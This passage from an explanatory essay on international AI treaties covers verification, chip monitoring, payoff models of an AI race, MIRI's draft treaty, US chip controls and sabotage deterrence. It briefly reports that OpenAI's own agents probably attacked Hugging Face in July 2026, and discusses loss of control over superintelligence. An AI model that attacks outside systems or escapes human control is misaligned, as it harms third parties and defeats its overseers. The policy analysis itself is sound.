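Daley (2026) objects in *Proving the Negative* that data showing whether a state is complying can also show how quickly it could mobilise its computers in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are and how its leading laboratories organise their work. States face this trade-off between openness and secrecy in arms control too, but Daley argues that AI makes it worse because better analysis extracts more secrets from the same data. States may therefore release less data, which leaves rivals less certain about compliance and leads them to demand more access.

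Baker and colleagues propose limiting leaks by having trusted machines analyse the data and release only a small amount of information, such as whether a test was passed. Daley supports designs that let the inspected state check exactly what information inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have tested ways of reducing leaks in small tasks, but have not shown that these would work across a whole inspection system against a hostile government.

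Technology also cannot settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements. The two governments had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Negotiators on AI would similarly have to decide how large a hidden training run they could tolerate, and opponents could always point to one that might escape detection.

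Monitoring also gives power to whoever controls it. A government could use a sensor to spy on a data centre, or use a register of chips to decide which companies and researchers may work. Some proposed chips would stop working unless they received regular approval, so a hostile state that controlled the approvals could shut down another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine the designs of all monitoring devices and take apart a random sample, and that any shutdown require approval from several parties.

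They would also confine monitoring to operations that use thousands of chips, which would leave universities and small companies alone. This is a sensible safeguard at first, but it conflicts with the need to keep lowering the limit. In the example above, inspectors would have to watch groups of only 88 chips after two years. Eventually, governments would have to choose between monitoring many more people and accepting that the capability would spread.

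### How soon it could work

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks a system secure enough for highly sensitive work could take a few years of intense effort. Funding has been small compared with the task. One grant programme gave \$4.1 million in 2024 for research on monitoring devices attached to chips, and another expected to give between \$2 million and \$10 million in 2025 for related hardware.

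Scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. Daley cites this as evidence that rivals can do useful technical work together before they agree on a treaty. But AI is changing too quickly for them to spend two decades on it, so he proposes short rounds of testing by governments, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists. Countries could run these in parallel at first, without waiting for a formal agreement.

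## Whether states would join an AI agreement and enforce it

Even with perfect inspections, governments would only learn whether others were keeping an AI agreement. As Daley points out, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. Whether the United States and China have such an interest depends largely on what their leaders think would happen to a country that raced ahead alone.

### How AI differs from climate change

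| | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Parties needed | Dozens of large emitters | The United States and China first, others later |
| Gain from not holding back | Cheaper energy and industry | Wealth, military power and perhaps a lasting lead |
| Agreement on the danger | Broad among scientists and most governments | Experts disagree widely |
| Visibility of harm | Measurable and growing | Some incidents, but perhaps no clear warning of the worst |
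| Speed | Decades | Months to years |

The small number of countries needed is the only factor that clearly favours an AI agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. In the basic coalition model, no more than three states keep to a demanding agreement. That limit severely weakens a climate treaty, but it matters much less for AI if two countries can achieve most of the benefit.

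However, a single country outside an agreement could do more damage with AI than with emissions. Emissions cuts by most countries still reduce warming when a few refuse to make them, but if one country builds an AI system that nobody can control, the others' restraint may only have delayed the harm.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race on AI into three parts: discounting the future, ignoring harm to others, and trying to win a contest. The first two also apply to a country that burns coal, but the third doesn't, because the country wins no prize for burning more than its rivals.

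Experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The AI incidents of 2026 were visible, but nobody can say how close they came to something worse. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups that knew a threshold existed but had little idea where it was almost always failed.

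Speed may be the biggest difference. The table shows how long some earlier treaties took after the first warning, although the date of that warning is always debatable.

| Treaty | Early warning | In force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 1974, when chemists linked CFCs to ozone loss | 1989 | 15 |
| UN climate convention | 1979, the first World Climate Conference | 1994 | 15 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1945, the first atomic bombs | 1970 | 25 |
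| Paris Agreement | 1979, the first World Climate Conference | 2016 | 37 |

In 2023, hundreds of prominent figures signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Montreal Protocol entered into force 15 years after scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. If an AI treaty took as long after the 2023 statement, it would enter into force in 2038.

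METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), both put the recent doubling time at about four months. At that rate, task length would grow from 16 hours to about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, in two years. The trend may not last, and METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

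Governments can move faster when only two of them have to agree. The first START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation, but New START took less than two years from the start of talks to entry into force. Its negotiators could reuse methods that both sides had already tested, which negotiators of an AI agreement cannot yet do.

### What racing alone would pay

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to race towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task). Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that holds back while the other races gets 0. In each pair below, country A's payoff comes first.

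If racing alone pays 4:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Countries A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get a payoff of 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust does not help, because a country that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only a penalty can change the outcome. Here the penalty would have to reduce a racing country's payoff by more than 1.

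If racing alone pays 2:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing alone is now worth less to a country than joint restraint, because the racer shares the danger it creates. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 1 + p. Holding back is the better choice if A thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that a race to superintelligence would be one. If so, verification may be enough, because it gives each country grounds to trust the other.

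Which of the two tables applies depends on how likely a racing country is to lose control of its AI and how bad that would be. Suppose a country that races alone and keeps control gets a payoff of 5.

| Payoff if it loses control | Chance of losing control | Average payoff from racing alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4 |
| 0 | 60% | 2 |
| −20 | 4% | 4 |
| −20 | 12% | 2 |

A leader who thinks of losing control as an expensive failure should prefer joint restraint only if the risk is above 40%, while one who thinks of it as a catastrophe should prefer restraint at anything above 8%. Two governments that agree the risk is between 8% and 40% could therefore still disagree about whether joint restraint is better. The example leaves the other payoffs unchanged, although a catastrophe would also hit the country that held back.

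Whether states would join also depends on what they expect to gain by leading or lose by falling behind. Daley notes that a country expecting its lead to become lasting and decisive has no reason to accept monitoring that would weaken that lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

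More formal work reaches similar conclusions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

In a trust dilemma, a mistaken belief about the other side can start a race that neither country wants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If that is right, American officials who assume that China is already racing could prompt it to start.

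### Catching a racer in time

Besides building trust, inspections can catch a racing country early enough for the other to start racing too, in which case both get 1. The table shows how confident a country must be that its rival intends to comply before holding back is the better choice.

| Chance of catching a racer in time | Confidence needed if racing alone pays 2 | Confidence needed if racing alone pays 4 |
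|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Holding back never pays |
| 33% | 33% | 100% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 12.5% |

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, countries can cooperate if they reliably detect cheating, because the other country's return to the race penalizes the cheater. This assumes that the country that held back can catch up completely. Restraint becomes less attractive if the cheater keeps a useful head start, and discovering the breach afterwards doesn't help if the first country to succeed gains a permanent advantage.

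The temptation may also be strongest for a country that has fallen behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last choice, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain the results. Governments may behave differently from laboratory participants, but the finding suggests that a treaty has to offer something to the country that is behind.

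### How a race erodes safety

Racing also affects how carefully developers work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its level of precaution. The fastest team wins, and its level of precaution determines the chance of avoiding disaster.

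A team also cares who wins. The model calls this enmity and measures it from 0 to 1. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's precautions are:

safety = lead in capability / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

There is a limit to how careful the leader can be, because beyond it the team in second place could overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions, and would gain by doing so. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity fell to 0.5, the chance would be 60%. If it fell to 0.2, the leader could choose complete safety.

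Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it tends to shrink the leader's advantage over the next team. The table covers the case where enmity is total and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | Average chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

*Racing to the precipice* describes as surprising its result that information increases the danger. Teams that know they are close together cut their precautions to stay ahead, while teams that know nothing gain less on average from doing so. The model has no treaty to inspect and its teams compete only once, so the result does not mean that countries should avoid inspections. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, hidden capabilities make it harder for them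 to keep to a slower pace. An agreement may therefore work better if inspectors confirm that each side is complying without revealing exactly who is ahead.

The model also leaves out laws, accidents before the race ends, and developers who want to be careful for their own sake, so its percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts. But it shows why a small group of governments that trust one another would have an easier task than a large group of rivals.

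### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have written a full treaty that would prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they say could take decades. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
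| Other training above 10²² operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Unrestricted |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one cluster | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train | Controlled or banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1 model took roughly 4×10²⁴ operations to train, four times the ban's threshold. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

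Sixteen H100s cost about \$500,000. At the realistic speed used earlier, they would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations but 18 days to reach 10²². Small private clusters therefore pose little threat to the ban, but the approval rule would depend partly on their owners' honesty.

The research restrictions are meant to stop better methods from making the limits obsolete. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to stay in contact with many of them. They accept that a handful of researchers working on a completely different approach with ordinary hardware might go undetected.

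As written, the draft treaty has a weakness: the United States or China could block a short-notice inspection of its own territory. An Executive Council must approve these inspections by consensus, and those two countries would be its only initial members. Both would still run their own intelligence operations, but the treaty would create the same veto problem that has often blocked action by the UN Security Council.

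A country that suspects a breach can demand an explanation within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members can carry out "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They must explain the action publicly and stop once the threat is gone.

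Members also promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation. A government whose data centre had just been bombed would have little reason to keep that promise. The legal case for attacking a country outside the treaty is even weaker, because that country has not agreed to the terms. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. Scher and colleagues argue that the speed of the danger may justify acting first, but many governments would probably reject that reading.

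Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such a treaty. They propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. This approach fits the history of arms control, but judging by the treaty timelines, it could take longer than AI development allows.

### Chips as a penalty and a reward

Countries need advanced chips to compete in the AI race, and the United States and its partners control most of the supply. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-headquartered company remote access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Before this, Chinese companies could often rent chips abroad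 that they could not legally import.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 758 H100s. At the speed used earlier, that many chips could perform just under 10²⁵ operations in a year, more than twice what DeepSeek's R1 took to train. The rule counts linked data centres together, but a company might also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones. The rule could slow Chinese companies at the frontier, but it allows training at nearly ten times the scale that MIRI's draft would ban.

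The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for approved buyers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department said it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The United States could use the same pressure to bring reluctant countries into an AI treaty.

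At present, however, the controls are not designed to encourage restraint. A penalty does that only if a country can avoid it by holding back, and a Chinese company cannot escape these rules by adopting American safety standards. The controls may give the United States a longer lead, which in the race model would let a careful leader take more precautions. They may also make China more determined to catch up and American leaders less willing to accept limits on both countries.

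The controls are also not very secure politically. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a split within the US government over issuing the rule and suggests that the rule stretches the department's legal authority. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test relations between the two countries. China also has leverage through its exports of rare earths and other critical minerals.

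Access to chips could also be a reward for joining. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, and MIRI's draft similarly lets only members own advanced AI chips. This could attract countries that have no realistic chance of making such chips themselves. In the race model, sharing the benefits would also reduce enmity, because losing the race would be less harmful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a related idea, in which developers promise in advance to share very large profits.

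China may not want this reward. By May 2026 the Trump administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese companies, but Beijing had held up the purchases. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* attributes this to concern about depending on foreign technology. Chinese AI companies wanted the chips, so the government might accept them on better terms, such as a supply that Washington could not cut off at will. But a supply that nobody can cut off would be of little use for enforcing a treaty.

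### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Because militaries want the capabilities a voluntary moratorium would restrict, Hendrycks and colleagues do not think rivals would keep one. They call a treaty without verification "toothless" and expect countries to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seems likely to give its owner dominance or to escape control. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

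A country would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects. It could then secretly corrupt data or disrupt training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, damaged Iranian centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power with cyberweapons, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks would be relatively easy, because a large data centre is hard to hide and very expensive to bury.

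The threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. Suppose racing alone is otherwise worth 4, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and a country whose project is sabotaged gets 0. A rival that holds back could then deter that country from racing if sabotage had more than a 25% chance of success. This doesn't require a treaty, although Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on which projects are acceptable, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks by mistake.

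*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that covert sabotage may become harder as developers improve their security. Deterrence would then depend on missiles and be dangerously unstable.

Governments would also find it much harder to recognise when to act than they do under nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, but AI improves continuously, and an ordinary commercial project may become threatening without any visible change. A government could wait until it was too late, or act early and start a war over a harmless project. If AI agents attacked it by accident, it might also suspect a foreign power. OpenAI needed about a week in July 2026 to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

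Military strikes might also make an agreement harder to verify. Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the strikes of June 2025. Bombing a data centre might similarly destroy the chips there and end the cooperation that had let other countries count the rest. China and the United States could also retaliate far more severely than Iran could.

Threatening sabotage could still give countries more time, or persuade them to accept inspections as a safer alternative. MIRI's draft and the sabotage strategy both ultimately rely on force, but the draft is at least meant to settle in advance what would justify it.

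### The case against an AI treaty

The US government's main argument is that it must not fall behind. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls American technological dominance a national security imperative, and Trump has repeatedly warned that regulation would hold back innovation. The concern about falling behind is a strong argument against a pause by the US alone, but a much weaker one against a verified joint pause. The concern about innovation applies even if China also stops, because both countries would give up medical, scientific and economic benefits, a loss that Scher and colleagues accept.

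China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposes efforts to obstruct other countries' progress. Beijing could see a freeze as a way to keep China in second place, and Washington could see it as giving up a lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina, thinks powerful American models have given China a real interest in rules on cyberattacks and crisis communication. She also thinks China sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it will probably pursue both safeguards and faster development.

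Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the premise of a race to superintelligence in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. On this view, states would gain less from racing than the payoff tables suggest, and a treaty that stopped development would give up large benefits to prevent an unlikely disaster.

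Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments cannot restrict AI to a few organisations for long, because the knowledge is widespread and costs keep falling. Trying would require intrusive controls and leave everyone depending on those few organisations, which might fail. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, for example by fixing vulnerable software and strengthening defences against disease.

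Resilience suffers much less from free-riding than a treaty does, because a country that protects its own hospitals and power grid gets much of the benefit whatever others do. Scher and colleagues reply that defences may not be enough. Some weapons are far cheaper to use than to defend against, and attackers may have the advantage for a time even where defence eventually wins. Resilience would also be little help against a superintelligence that people could not control. Governments have good reason to invest in resilience either way, but how far it can replace limits on AI development depends on whether such systems are likely soon.

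Critics also worry about how much power an AI treaty would give governments. Governments would track chips, approve training and monitor researchers, and the two strongest AI powers would control the main decisions. Smaller countries might see this as a repeat of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which five countries kept their nuclear weapons and most others accepted inspections. If they resented the arrangement, fewer might join, even if the technical checks worked.

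Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because they expect that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would command it. They also think narrow legal powers, multilateral control and public reporting could limit abuse of the treaty. Their comparison is persuasive to someone who expects controllable superintelligence soon, but less so to someone who doubts it is coming, because the new surveillance powers are a certain drawback and the concentration of power they would prevent is speculative.
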